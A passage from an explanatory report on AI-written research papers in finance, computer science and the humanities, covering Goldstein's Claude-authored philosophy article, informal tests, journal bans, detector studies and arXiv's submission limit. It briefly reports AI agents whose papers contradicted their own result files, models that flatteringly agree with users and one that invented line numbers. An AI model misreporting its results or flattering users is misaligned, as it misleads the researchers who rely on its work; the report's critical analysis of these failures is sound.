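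Robert Novy-Marx of the University of Rochester and Mihail Velikov of Pennsylvania State University automated a narrower kind of study, in which finance researchers look for signals that predict which shares will outperform others. These signals are often calculated from company accounts. Novy-Marx and Velikov tested more than 30,000 possible signals, compared them with about 200 that other researchers had already published, and kept 95 that seemed both new and predictive.

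A program wrote a standard report on each signal, with the data and results but no explanation of why the signal worked. A language model then named each signal and wrote four complete papers about it. According to *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, one version attributed the result to investors' slow reaction to news, one to companies' production decisions and one to people's consumption, while the model chose the explanation for the fourth. Moneycab's *KI erstellt blitzschnell wissenschaftliche Werke* reports that the 380 papers took twelve hours.

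The statistical part is more trustworthy than the speed suggests, because people designed the tests and every signal went through the same procedure. Strict filters were essential because a conventional 5% test would pass about 1,500 of the 30,000 signals even if none had any predictive value.

The explanations are much weaker. A theory gains support when it predicts a result that could have turned out otherwise. Here the model wrote each theory to fit a result it already had, and it could do so from three different starting points. Many of the 380 papers must therefore be wrong about the main cause, even if every table is correct. Human researchers also fit theories to known results, a practice called HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), but they rarely publish four competing explanations of the same result at once. A referee who sees only one of the papers may not notice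 the problem.

Moneycab describes the papers as hardly distinguishable from human work. This seems to be a judgement of their form, and accounts of the project mention no test in which referees tried to tell the two apart. Novy-Marx and Velikov designed the research and the model mainly supplied the theories and the prose, so the papers are not fully automated. Penn State reports that Velikov called them "an early warning signal of what's coming".

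### Has a social-science journal accepted a fully automated paper?

There appears to be no public case of an established journal in economics, management or another social science accepting an AI-written paper. The closest cases fall short in different ways.

*Organization Science* invited revisions of 15 papers with mostly AI-written abstracts, but nobody knows how much of the research was automated. Nearly all of the journal's published articles have abstracts with little or no detectable AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues also looked for rejected papers that had later appeared in other journals. Of the 412 with AI scores above 70%, about eight (1.9%) had been published, none in a selective journal. The rate was 0.8% for rejected papers with scores below 15%. The eight papers show that largely AI-written text can pass peer review somewhere in the field, but their authors may have done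 the research themselves.

Other acceptances come from venues set up for AI. The economics paper at Agents4Science had human co-authors. At the Agentic Journal of Political Science, both the authors and the reviewers are AI agents. The Generative Economic Review, which started in May 2026, has three AI reviewers and a human editor who decides. Its first paper, *Generative Knowledge* (2026), lists an AI agent as its author, but it is the journal's own mission statement, so its publication is little evidence of research quality.

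A lack of submissions may partly explain why there is no declared acceptance. Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a system that writes finance papers from start to finish. He has made 22 of them public and is looking for collaborators to submit work to journals, according to *Finance & Econometrics Applications*. Review in economics is also slow, and APE wrote its papers only in 2026.

Journals may also be accepting papers without being told that AI wrote them. By July 2026, about a quarter of new working papers at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a leading American research organisation, contained AI-assisted writing. The *Journal of Political Economy* plans to raise its submission fee to as much as $500 in 2027 to discourage poor AI-written papers. The fee may deter people who submit many papers, but $500 is a small amount for an author who expects one polished paper to be accepted.

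## Can AI write publishable papers in the humanities?

No humanities journal is publicly known to have accepted a fully automated paper, but one philosophy journal, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, knowingly published an article in August 2026 that the AI system Claude mostly wrote. The philosopher Simon Goldstein supplied the thesis and supervised the work. The journal then banned such papers. Most of the other evidence comes from informal tests in which a scholar had a model draft a paper and judged the result. Each test is a single case, and there appear to be none from history or literary studies.

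### An article written mostly by Claude

*Philosophy & Public Affairs* is a well-known journal of moral and political philosophy. Goldstein, an associate professor at the University of Hong Kong, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the text, corrected errors and approved each draft, and Claude did the rest. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing a paper with a PhD student.

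The article is therefore human-steered, like Schwartz's physics paper. But Schwartz gave Claude only written instructions, while Goldstein also worked on the text and arguments himself. That makes it harder to tell how good the article would have been without him.

Writing is a larger part of research in philosophy than in physics. A physicist can finish a calculation before anyone drafts the paper, but a philosopher usually works out an argument while writing it, by choosing examples, stating the premises exactly and answering objections. A model that writes most of a philosophy paper has therefore probably contributed more to its substance than one that writes up a finished experiment.

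The journal's editors knew about Claude's role, but it is unclear whether the referees did. If the referees thought a person had written the article, their approval is good evidence that it met the journal's usual standard. If they knew, they may have been harsher than usual, or more lenient because they wanted to see the experiment go ahead. Both Goldstein and the editor in chief, Jason Brennan of Georgetown University, described the publication as an experiment, so curiosity may have influenced the decision. One acceptance also can't show how often this way of working succeeds.

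The journal lists Goldstein as the only author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgments, which it prints at the end, so someone could read the whole article before learning how it was written. *Philosophically speaking* (Linacre, 2026) reports that the editor said it was reasonable to ask whether journals should require more prominent disclosure.

Another leading journal, *Ethics*, had already adopted an AI policy. Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* explains that the journal refuses papers with an AI author or co-author and requires authors to disclose which tools they used and how. Under the policy, it is plagiarism to present AI-generated sentences or a model's list of objections as one's own. The editor had earlier suggested, in Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, that AI-written text should appear in quotation marks, like text borrowed from a person, which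 would have applied to most of Goldstein's article.

The controversy is weak evidence about the article's quality, because critics could object to how Goldstein wrote it without finding fault with the argument. Later that month, for example, Daniel Kaufman published a long attack on the use of AI in philosophical research but did not discuss the article's argument. Detailed replies from specialists would be much better evidence of whether the argument is good.

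### Why the journal banned such papers

On 24 August, less than two weeks after Goldstein's account appeared, Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reported the journal's ban on AI-authored content. Seth Lazar of Johns Hopkins University, an associate editor of the journal, shared the new policy and its rationale. The rationale is that journals identify talented researchers and give them credentials, as well as spreading new knowledge, and that researchers have many other ways to share their findings but few to prove their ability.

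This reason applies even if AI-written papers are good. Suppose a university is choosing between two job candidates, each with one article in the same journal. The first wrote the article alone, and the second supplied a thesis and had a model write most of the rest. The two articles may be equally good, but the second is weaker evidence that its author can construct a careful argument. The second candidate may be very good at supervising a model, which could well be a useful skill, but the hiring committee thinks it is measuring the ability to construct an argument.

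The ban is therefore compatible with the article having met the journal's standard. The editors may even expect more AI-written papers to meet it, since referees could reject bad ones without a new rule.

The main difficulty with requiring human authorship is enforcement. In a comment on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), Eli Alshanetsky argues that without a public method of verification, such a rule depends on authors' promises and editors' hunches. Goldstein told the journal that he had used AI. Under the ban, an author who discloses this will be rejected, while one who conceals it may get full credit for the paper.

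Another response is to stop using journals as credentials. A post on the philosophy blog Digressions & Impressions points out that leading philosophy journals produce prestige by accepting extremely few papers, which slows the spread of knowledge. If AI made publication worthless as a signal, universities would have to find another way to judge candidates, and journals could concentrate on circulating good work. That might be better in the long run, but it would not help people looking for a job now.

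### A political theory paper in under two hours

In February 2026, the political scientist Yascha Mounk tried to find out whether a model could write a competent paper in political theory, the field in which he had trained. He describes the test in Persuasion's *The Humanities Are About to Be Automated*:

1. He asked Claude Opus 4.6 to help write a paper that a top journal could publish. Claude looked at recent articles and proposed five ideas, and Mounk picked one.
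2. He uploaded two recent papers from the journal *Political Theory* and asked for an outline that followed the field's conventions.
3. Claude wrote the paper section by section, and Mounk gave one round of general feedback on each.

The whole process took less than two hours, and Mounk spent much of that time reading.

Claude's paper is about what it calls epistemic domination. Political theorists have often compared large companies to governments, for example by asking whether a boss is a kind of dictator. The paper argues that this comparison misses the more important power of companies such as Google and OpenAI, which is their control over the conditions under which people form beliefs. These companies influence what people encounter and what seems plausible to them, and with generative AI they also produce some of the material people base their opinions on. The paper connects this to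 Tocqueville's and Mill's fears about conformity of thought.

Mounk was confident that a serious journal would publish the paper after minor revisions. He considered submitting it under false pretences to prove this but decided against it, so no referee has tested his judgement.

Mounk also left the references as they were, although Claude had urged him to check some page numbers and the wording of quotations from less familiar texts, such as letters between Mill and Tocqueville. The few references he looked up seemed correct, but he expected mistakes among the others. An invented quotation from Mill would be a serious fault in a paper that interprets Mill.

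Mounk's feedback, which he calls minimal, drew on years of training. He thought some of the five ideas were better than others and chose one that seemed promising. He also noticed that the section on Mill spent too long on the second chapter of *On Liberty*, which every political theorist knows, and told Claude to use more obscure texts. Someone outside the field would probably have accepted the familiar version, and a referee might have rejected it as unoriginal.

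The paper's originality is also uncertain. In a summary for general readers, Claude called epistemic domination "the single greatest untheorized threat to self-governance", but many people have written about the power of technology companies over public opinion, so a referee would want to know what the new concept adds. Mounk was well placed to judge whether the paper was competent, but he no longer works mainly in political theory, and a specialist in this debate might be less impressed.

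The test still shows how quickly AI can produce a plausible draft. If a political theorist can get one in two hours, journals will receive many more such drafts, whether or not they deserve publication.

### A paper on the raven paradox

John Quiggin, an academic who works on decision theory, describes a similar attempt in *Ravens and robots* (2026). He used Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches for sources and writes reports, to produce a paper about a well-known problem in the philosophy of science.

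Carl Hempel's problem concerns the claim that all ravens are black. Seeing a black raven seems to support it. But the claim is logically equivalent to "every non-black thing is not a raven", and a white shoe supports that. It seems to follow that looking at shoes is a way to learn about ravens. Most philosophers who have written on the subject accept this conclusion but think a white shoe adds extremely little support.

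Quiggin's objection was to imagine a world with only one raven and one shoe, each of which may or may not be black. If their colours are independent,

P(raven is black | shoe is white) = P(raven is black),

so the white shoe is no evidence at all. Deep Research informed him that the statistician I. J. Good had put forward a more complicated version of this argument in the 1960s, without settling the dispute. It also defended the majority view, which forced him to refine his own. He ended up arguing that Hempel's project was impossible, because nobody can say what an observation supports without some model of the world.

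This shows how a model can improve a philosophical paper. Quiggin learned about Good's work before writing anything, and a referee who knew that work might well have rejected the simple version. But Deep Research eventually agreed with him, which he considers typical of language models, so its agreement is little evidence that he was right. A philosopher who relied on a model to test an argument could easily stop testing it too soon.

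Quiggin had no plans to submit the paper, so this case also lacks a referee's verdict.

### An AI draft against a human edit

Andrew Maynard, who has written about technology and risk for decades, compared two versions of a paper that extended his own work. The subject is on the edge of the humanities, but the comparison is relevant to academic prose in any field. In Future of Being Human's *Publish or Perish*, he says he spent a couple of days getting Claude Fable 5 to write and revise the paper. The paper's contribution impressed him, but he found the text frustrating to read. He then spent three days editing it line by line, and changed the presentation far more than the ideas.

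Maynard removed the names and gave both versions to Fable 5, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. All four preferred the original AI version. Fable 5 praised it for being more compressed, explaining less and ending each paragraph with a "mic drop" moment. Maynard thinks these same features make the text hard to read.

He stresses that this is one comparison. It tests taste in prose, not AI research against human research, because both versions contain mostly the same AI-generated analysis and both reflect his guidance. The judges were four language models, which may rate text that resembles their own more highly. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among four people, since AI reviewers tend to judge in similar ways.

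The result is a reason for scholars to be careful about how they use AI reviewers. Maynard has met a growing number of people who believe a paper is good because several AI reviewers rated it highly. Scholars who revise their papers until the models rate them highly may make them worse for human readers. That risk is particularly serious in the humanities, where AI reviewers have also missed flaws that experts had deliberately put into arguments.

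### What journals receive and publish

Editors see many more AI-written papers than these experiments produced, and their impressions are less favourable. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace that AI makes articles sound better, but "the underlying argument isn't quite there" (*AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself*, 2026). David Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, expects AI systems to drive a significant part of philosophical research eventually, but he writes in *AI for Philosophy* (2026) that many of the AI-generated papers philosophy journals now receive are of dubious quality.

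These impressions probably make AI-written papers look worse than they are, because editors notice the clumsy ones and may never suspect a good one from a careful author.

To estimate how much AI writing is published, Max Noichl of Utrecht University ran an AI-text detector on 11,954 philosophy papers published from 2021 to 2026. *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (Noichl, 2026) reports that the flagged share rose after 2022 and reached about 12% in 2026. Some of the flagged papers appeared in what he calls decent journals.

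The estimate depends on the detector and on where Noichl set the threshold, as he acknowledges in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026). Suppose the detector catches every paper with AI writing but also flags 5% of the others. The true share *s* then satisfies

*s* + 0.05 × (1 − *s*) = 0.12,

which gives about 7.4%. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the answer is 11.1%. The papers from 2021 are a useful check, because they predate ChatGPT and almost any that the detector flags must be false alarms.

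So referees have almost certainly approved philosophy papers that contain a lot of AI writing. But as with the AI-written papers at ICLR, a detector can't show who had the ideas.

Referees who suspect that a paper was written by AI have few ways to confirm it. Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) advises them to collect suspicious passages and send them to the editor. It warns against using a detector, because uploading the manuscript may breach confidentiality and because detectors may be inaccurate. Noichl considers the best detectors fairly reliable now, so confidentiality seems the stronger objection. A journal could still run a check itself with authors' permission.

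### The AI Philosophy Competition

A contest may soon provide better evidence about what AI can do in philosophy. Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore launched the AI Philosophy Competition to measure AI's philosophical abilities in a way that other philosophers can inspect, according to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*. Each entrant could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. AI had to generate most of each essay, but the rules allowed some human guidance. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

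The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne and other prominent philosophers. First prize is $3,000, and the organisers have set aside another $5,000 for creative methods.

The competition improves on the tests by Mounk and Quiggin because the judges did not help write the essays. Entrants also had to explain how they produced each essay. If the winners mostly gave a model a short prompt, that would be strong evidence of what the model can do on its own. If they supplied the thesis and rewrote the weak parts, the results would be closer to Goldstein's article.

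However, the selection effect could be very large. An entrant could generate hundreds of essays and submit the best three, and the judges will then pick the best of those. The methodology reports could help readers estimate this effect if entrants say how many essays they discarded.

The contest also has not announced any human-written essays for comparison, and the judges know that every entry is mostly AI-generated. Even a correct ranking wouldn't by itself show whether any entry is publishable. The organisers could test this by asking the judges whether a good journal should accept each essay, or by mixing in unpublished essays written by people. The most convincing follow-up would be to send the best essays to a journal that allows AI-written papers, with referees who don't know how the essays were written.

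### History and literary studies

There appears to be no public case of a history or literary-studies journal accepting a largely AI-written paper, and no test like Mounk's in either field. The evidence from philosophy and political theory is therefore a weak basis for conclusions about the humanities as a whole.

One exchange between philosophers gives a small hint of what could go wrong in literary work. A commenter called Michel wrote on Daily Nous that he had asked Claude to locate a couplet in a famous epic poem, and it named several wrong sources. When he gave it a 700-page file of the right poem, it made up book and line numbers. Matthew Braham replied that Michel should have told the model to show the passage or admit that it could not find it. Kenny Easwaran added that language models are especially bad at locating exact text, and suggested a program that asks the model about the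 poem one paragraph at a time.

This is one person's experience with one task, and Easwaran's method would probably prevent the problem. But a literary scholar's argument often depends on exact wording and on where a passage occurs. An unsupervised model that invents line numbers would produce papers that a specialist could reject after checking a single quotation.

Scholars may also move towards work that is harder for models. Digressions & Impressions suggests that some humanities fields may already be putting more value on material with no secondary literature, or on ephemera, such as leaflets and tickets that people did not intend to keep.

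### Should journals judge only the work?

Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue in *Publishing Robots* that journals should judge only the work itself, and so should be open to good papers written by AI. They ask the reader to imagine refereeing an article that summarises the literature accurately, solves a real problem in a new way and is beautifully written. The article would be no worse, they say, if it turned out that an AI system had written it.

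Eva and colleagues propose a Sponsorship Model, in which a journal considers an AI manuscript only if at least one person sponsors it. This should limit the drawbacks of their proposal, since someone would still have to put their name to each paper. Goldstein did everything a sponsor would do and more. Eva and colleagues also reject the objections that their policy would wreck the academic job market, discourage people from doing philosophy and violate justified publishing norms. However, sponsorship does not solve the problem of credentials unless employers treat sponsoring a paper differently from writing one.

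A co-editor of the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* takes a similar view in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*'s *Strokovna revija*. The journal now receives papers that are mostly or entirely AI-written and uses the detector Pangram to identify them. The editor asks why the journal should reject such a paper if the best human and AI reviewers agree that it meets the journal's standards.

This position suits that journal particularly well, because it was founded to publish well-argued papers on sensitive subjects and lets authors use pseudonyms. Authors who use one give up most of the career benefit of publishing, so the journal already puts a paper's argument ahead of its value as a credential. The same policy would be more disruptive at a journal that hiring committees rely on.

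The philosopher N. Ángel Pinillos argues that a medical journal would be making a terrible mistake if it rejected a paper containing a cure for a deadly disease because AI wrote it, and asks why philosophy should be different. In *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, the psychologist Paul Bloom applies the idea to papers that a person writes with AI assistance. He argues that if experts preferred the AI-assisted version of a paper in a blind comparison, refusing the help would be irresponsible, just as choosing an inferior statistical test would be. He makes an exception if using AI does enough harm in other ways, for instance to workers or the environment.

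Some philosophers replied that their subject is more like a conversation or a game. One said that using AI for a paper would be like looking up the answer to the day's Wordle, a word puzzle. That is a good reason for someone who enjoys philosophy to do it without AI, but a weaker reason for a journal to reject a paper, because journal readers usually hope to learn something, and they can learn it from a paper written with AI.

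### Is human authorship evidence of quality?

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but he objects that readers don't know in advance which arguments are sound. They have limited time and often can't check every detail, so they need evidence about which texts deserve attention. Expert authorship is some evidence that a text is worth reading, and Schwitzgebel thinks this would hold even if a language model had produced exactly the same words.

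He gives two reasons why a person's approval of an AI-written draft is not enough. Experts choose words with a sensitivity that they may not be aware of, and a model's wording lacks it. People also easily accept an approximate phrase that they would never have written themselves. The second reason applies to Goldstein's article, since he approved text that he had not written, although he edited some of it.

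Dale Miller replied in the Daily Nous discussion that authorship matters much less once a good journal has published the paper, because acceptance by a journal like *Ethics* is already strong evidence that a paper is worth reading. A commenter called Grumpy Logician answered that published papers vary greatly in quality, and that the author has usually thought about the subject much more than the referees have.

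Who is right depends on how reliable the referees are. Suppose that 40% of expert-written submissions and 10% of AI-written ones deserve publication (these shares are invented). The table shows the probability that a paper deserves publication before review and after acceptance by unreliable or strict referees. Unreliable referees accept 48% of good papers and 17% of bad ones, like the NeurIPS committees in 2021. Strict referees accept 50% of good papers and 1% of bad ones.

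| | Expert-written paper | AI-written paper |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 40% | 10% |
| Accepted by unreliable referees | 65% | 24% |
| Accepted by strict referees | 97% | 85% |

If referees are strict, Miller is nearly right and a reader has little reason to care who wrote the paper, but authorship remains very informative after publication if referees are unreliable. The low acceptance rates of leading philosophy journals do not show which case is realistic, because a journal that chose one submission in twenty by lottery would also have a low acceptance rate.

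Schwitzgebel's argument also depends on AI-written papers being worse on average. If models improve until 40% of their papers deserve publication, the two columns become identical. His argument is therefore a good reason for caution about current papers but not for a permanent ban, and he does not call for rejecting all use of language models in philosophical writing.

Braham suggested that if an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, the proof would surely be worth reading. Kris Rhodes replied that a reader first sees only the claim that an AI system has proved it, and most such claims were not worth anyone's time when they had this exchange in July. Claude did prove the hypothesis in November, and a proof checker confirmed that the proof was correct.

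Philosophy mostly lacks such a check. Braham points out that careful reasoning can test some philosophical claims, such as Kant's claim that his formulations of the basic moral law are equivalent. But people still have to do that reasoning, which takes much longer than a model takes to write another paper. Patrick Lin argues that ignoring AI-written texts is a sensible way for busy readers to limit their workload, even though some may be good.

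A commenter called Meme noticed that when a human author's reasoning is hard to follow, readers normally assume that it makes sense and is worth the effort. Meme could no longer assume this with an AI-written passage. Philosophy papers are often difficult, so losing that trust would make them considerably more tiring to read.

One compromise is to publish AI-assisted work separately and label it clearly. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) proposes such a venue, where authors disclose how they used AI. Readers like Lin could then skip these papers, and employers would know that AI was used. But authors would have little reason to choose that venue if an ordinary journal might accept the same paper without disclosure.

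### Is philosophy about finding truths?

Goldstein told Daily Nous that his goal is to discover "new, important truths", and that using AI well leads to more of them. Kaufman (2026) rejects this view of philosophy in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*. Philosophers have disagreed about free will, morality and knowledge for millennia, and theories that seemed dead keep coming back. Kaufman concludes that the subject will never produce an agreed stock of truths. He compares it to literature, where it matters whose outlook and voice a work expresses. On that view, an AI-written paper could pass review and still lack much of what makes philosophy worth reading.

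One commenter replies to Kaufman that philosophy seems never to make progress because the questions it answers move to other fields. Whether matter consists of atoms, for example, was once a philosophical question and now belongs to physics. Another commenter, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, accepts that philosophers rarely settle the big questions but argues that they still accumulate results by learning which objections a theory faces and which versions of it fail. Much of this work is trying out combinations of theories and objections, which Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to become very good at.

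Jimenez-Cordero's description fits much of what philosophy journals publish, including the argument about ravens and shoes. Current models seem well able to write papers of that kind when an expert supervises them. Kaufman's objection has more force for work whose value depends on a person's experience or point of view, such as an essay on grief. But ordinary journals usually ask referees to judge whether an argument is new and convincing, and a paper can meet that standard without expressing anyone's outlook on life.

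## Why does the record differ between computer science and the humanities?

Reviewers have accepted several mostly AI-written papers in computer science, but only one such article is publicly known in the humanities. Researchers may have tested fewer AI-written papers in the humanities, those papers may be worse, or humanities venues may be less willing to publish them. Only the difference in numbers is clear. No study appears to have compared the quality of AI-written papers across the two fields, and established venues in both resist openly AI-written work.

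### How many papers have researchers tested?

The two largest tests in computer science, ResearchArena and FARS, produced 283 papers between them. Only a handful of attempts in the humanities have been publicly described, and an expert guided the model in each.

Agents4Science widened this gap. *Science or Slop?* (2026) analysed 247 submissions, of which 178 were in computer and data sciences and 171 proposed a new method. The conference did not invite work from the humanities. Other fields outside computer science have had large tests, such as Project APE's 1,000 economics papers, so the shortage of tests is specific to the humanities.

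Fields can differ in acceptances simply because they differ in how many AI-written papers are submitted. Suppose an AI-written paper has a 5% chance of acceptance in either field, and teams submit 100 papers in computer science and four in philosophy. The chance of at least one acceptance is about 99% in computer science (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) and about 19% in philosophy (1 − 0.95⁴). The near-absence of accepted AI-written papers in the humanities is therefore very weak evidence that models are worse at writing humanities papers.

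### Has anyone judged both fields by the same standard?

No study appears to have had the same reviewers judge AI-written papers from both computer science and the humanities. Agents4Science came closest, because its three AI reviewers read papers from every science it covered. But according to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, the organisers had given those reviewers sample reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, so they would have judged a philosophy paper by that conference's standards. The 45 scientists in Kim and colleagues' study worked in the physical, biological and health sciences. The experiment with deliberately damaged Chinese papers covered philosophy and three social sciences, but not computer science.

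Suitable human papers for comparison are also scarce outside computer science. *Science or Slop?* paired each Agents4Science submission with a human-written paper, either cited by the submission or drawn from a pool of ICLR 2026 papers. It found a match that met all its criteria for 185 submissions, and paired the other 62, on subjects such as physics, biology, medicine and finance, with the closest paper available.

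Hardly anyone is qualified to review both a machine-learning paper and an article on Kant, so a fair test would need different reviewers in each field. Specialists in each field could review a mix of unselected AI-written papers and ordinary human submissions without knowing which were which. Comparing the gap between AI and human papers in each field would then allow for one field's reviewers being harsher.

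Such a test would need about 200 AI-written papers per field to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 20% acceptance rate in one field from a 10% rate in the other. Comparing the fields by the gap between AI-written and human-written papers would take more. Until someone runs a test like this, nobody can say whether AI-written papers are better in computer science than in the humanities.

### Are humanities venues less willing to publish them?

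Formal bans on AI writing were rare across all fields in early 2025. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the rules of 5,114 leading journals that January. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no identifiable policy, 27 banned it and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. But most of these policies cover AI help with writing and editing, so they do not show that a journal would accept a paper produced entirely by a model.

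Some venues in the humanities and social sciences have since become stricter. *Philosophy & Public Affairs* banned AI-authored content after publishing Goldstein's article. In September 2026, E-International Relations, an online publication about world politics, adopted a rule to reject any submission that appears even partly AI-generated. SocArXiv, which hosts social-science preprints, has a policy to reduce AI-generated content. Its director, Philip Cohen, suggests that such work may fit better on aiXiv, which accepts it.

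But leading computer-science venues do not accept fully automated papers either. ICLR's workshop chair said that the main conference does not allow them, and NeurIPS requires people to write its position papers. In October 2025, arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, stopped accepting computer-science reviews and position papers that had not already passed peer review. It gave AI-generated submissions as a reason.

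These rules are strictest for papers that mainly offer an argument or an overview, which are common in the humanities. The type of paper may therefore matter more than the discipline. But computer science has more venues willing to host experiments with AI-written papers, such as the workshop that let Sakana AI submit three, and that probably explains part of the difference in numbers.

### How much AI writing is there in each field?

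Studies that use text detectors cover many more papers than the acceptance record does. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, compared arXiv titles and abstracts in four fields. They ran the detector Pangram on 100 papers per field per month and used a method called Alpha on larger samples. Alpha estimates the share of AI writing in a group of papers from the adjectives they contain. The percentages below are calculated from their estimated counts.

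| Field | Pangram, 2023 | Pangram, 2025 | Alpha, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 2.6% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| Statistics | 1.4% | 11.6% | 9.8% |
| Physics | 0.9% | 10.2% | 11.6% |
| Mathematics | 0.3% | 3.0% | 0.7% |

In computer science, Pangram flagged about 39% of reviews and position papers in 2025 and 19% of other papers. (Elazar and Antoniak's text gives 43.3% and 23.3%, which do not match their counts.) The other papers still made up about 85% of the flagged total because there were so many more of them.

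The subfields of computer science also differ. In a separate sample, the share of AI-generated papers was highest in Computers & Society.

| Subfield | Reviews and position papers | AI-generated papers |
|---|---|---|
| Computers & Society | 49.2% | 20.2% |
| Cryptography & Security | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Artificial Intelligence | 15.8% | 13.0% |
| Human-Computer Interaction | 23.3% | 11.3% |
| Software Engineering | 23.4% | 10.6% |
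| Machine Learning | 5.7% | 9.9% |
| Computation & Language | 9.4% | 8.8% |
| Information Retrieval | 13.4% | 7.8% |
| Computer Vision | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| Robotics | 3.7% | 6.7% |

Subfields with more reviews and position papers tended to have more AI writing, with a correlation of 0.89, or about 0.65 without Computers & Society. That subfield includes some digital humanities and social research, so AI writing is not confined to papers that report experiments.

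These figures probably overstate how many papers a model wrote in full. Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the complete text of 430 computer-science papers with flagged abstracts, and it flagged only 58%. They did not check papers with unflagged abstracts, so they would have missed any with AI writing only in the body.

### What about the humanities?

arXiv has no humanities section, and the broader studies say little about the humanities. He and Bu estimated AI writing in 5.2 million abstracts and checked the trends in 164,579 full texts. AI writing grew fastest in the physical sciences, a category that includes mathematics and computer science, and more slowly in the social sciences. They had no separate category for the humanities.

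Thelwall and Kousha's *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 words and phrases that language models supposedly favour. On average, the share of articles containing each term rose by 12 percentage points from 2021 to 2025 in the journal *Information*, 10 in *Electronics*, 7 in *Mathematics* and 5 in *Religions*. Kousha and Thelwall (2025) tracked 12 terms across six databases and also found that their use grew much faster in science and engineering than in the arts and humanities.

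The two studies differ on the social sciences, which had some of the largest increases at MDPI but much less growth than science and engineering in the databases. One reason may be that the MDPI journals with the largest increases cover information and finance, which are close to computing. Both results suggest less AI writing in the humanities than in computer science, but one journal about religion cannot represent history, philosophy and literary studies.

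The choice of measure also matters. Siler examined 7.3 million articles from four publishers and estimated that 57% of those published in 2025 showed some influence from language models, up from 12% in 2023. The affected articles range from those with slight changes in vocabulary to those that a model wrote almost entirely.

### Why AI wording does not mean automated research

A detector can show only whether a person or a model chose the words, as with the flagged papers at ICLR. If a historian spends five years in an archive, writes a chapter in Portuguese and has a model translate it, a detector may flag the English version even though the historian did all the research.

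Translation and polishing probably account for much of the AI wording in journals. He and Bu found that AI wording grew faster among authors in countries where English is not the main language, and they acknowledge that their method cannot separate polishing from generated content. So if computer science has seven times as much AI wording as mathematics, it may not have seven times as many automated papers. In mathematics, a model can also supply the decisive idea for a proof that a person writes up, so the paper may contain no AI wording.

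Authors' disclosures could help to separate these cases, but they are rare. Only 76 of 75,172 full texts published since 2023 disclosed AI help with writing. About two-thirds of the 76 appeared in journals with AI policies, which is close to the proportion of all journals that have such policies. In Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Alex Glynn, who studies research literacy at the University of Louisville, said he "would describe it as a lie" when authors don't disclose their AI use, and rejected the idea that they are merely being cautious.

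AI writing also grew at about the same rate in journals with and without policies, which suggests that disclosure rules do little to discourage it. This comparison does not show whether bans work, because few journals had one and He and Bu did not know when each policy took effect.

### arXiv's growth and its new limit

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Growth also sped up within those two years. With the figure of 26,646 for September 2025, from RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, submissions rose by 30% in the first year and 51% in the second.

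arXiv attributes part of this growth to AI tools that make research faster and easier. The section on artificial intelligence grew more than sixfold in two years, while the flow to the other sections doubled, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. (Since total submissions slightly less than doubled, the other sections together must have grown a little more slowly than that.) The subject has also attracted many more researchers, so not all of the extra papers are AI-written.

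On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month in all fields. It calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Rejected papers count toward the limit. A paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it, so a team of five could still submit ten papers a month. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv also suspends authors for a year if their papers contain clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as references to works that do not exist.

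The limit will make it harder to release an AI system's complete output there. One person would need almost five years to post ResearchArena's 117 papers. Developers who want to avoid the selection effect may have to publish elsewhere, while the limit will barely affect those who post only their best papers.

### Experiments on a computer and automatic checks

One common explanation is that an AI system can do a whole computer-science study on a computer. This fits the large batches of papers in machine learning, economics and finance, and the lack of fully automated laboratory biology. It does not explain the shortage in philosophy, where most papers need no experiment. A good test would have the same agent write two kinds of literary research papers, some counting stylistic features across thousands of digitised novels and others interpreting a single poem. If the ability to run experiments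 matters, specialists should find the first kind much closer to human work.

Automatic checking is a related but separate advantage. When a program can score a result, an AI system can try many versions and keep the best, and developers can train models on similar problems. Computer-checked proofs in mathematics are the clearest success. But a check helps only if the system applies it to the claims that matter. Many papers by ResearchArena's agents contradicted the agents' own result files, even though the agents could have compared the two.

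Scholars could build partial checks for the humanities, such as a program that tests whether a quotation appears on the cited page. They could give it to half of a group of AI agents, then have referees judge all the agents' papers without knowing which agents had used it. If invented quotations disappeared but the referees' scores hardly changed, weak arguments would be the bigger problem.

### Public reviews and quick decisions

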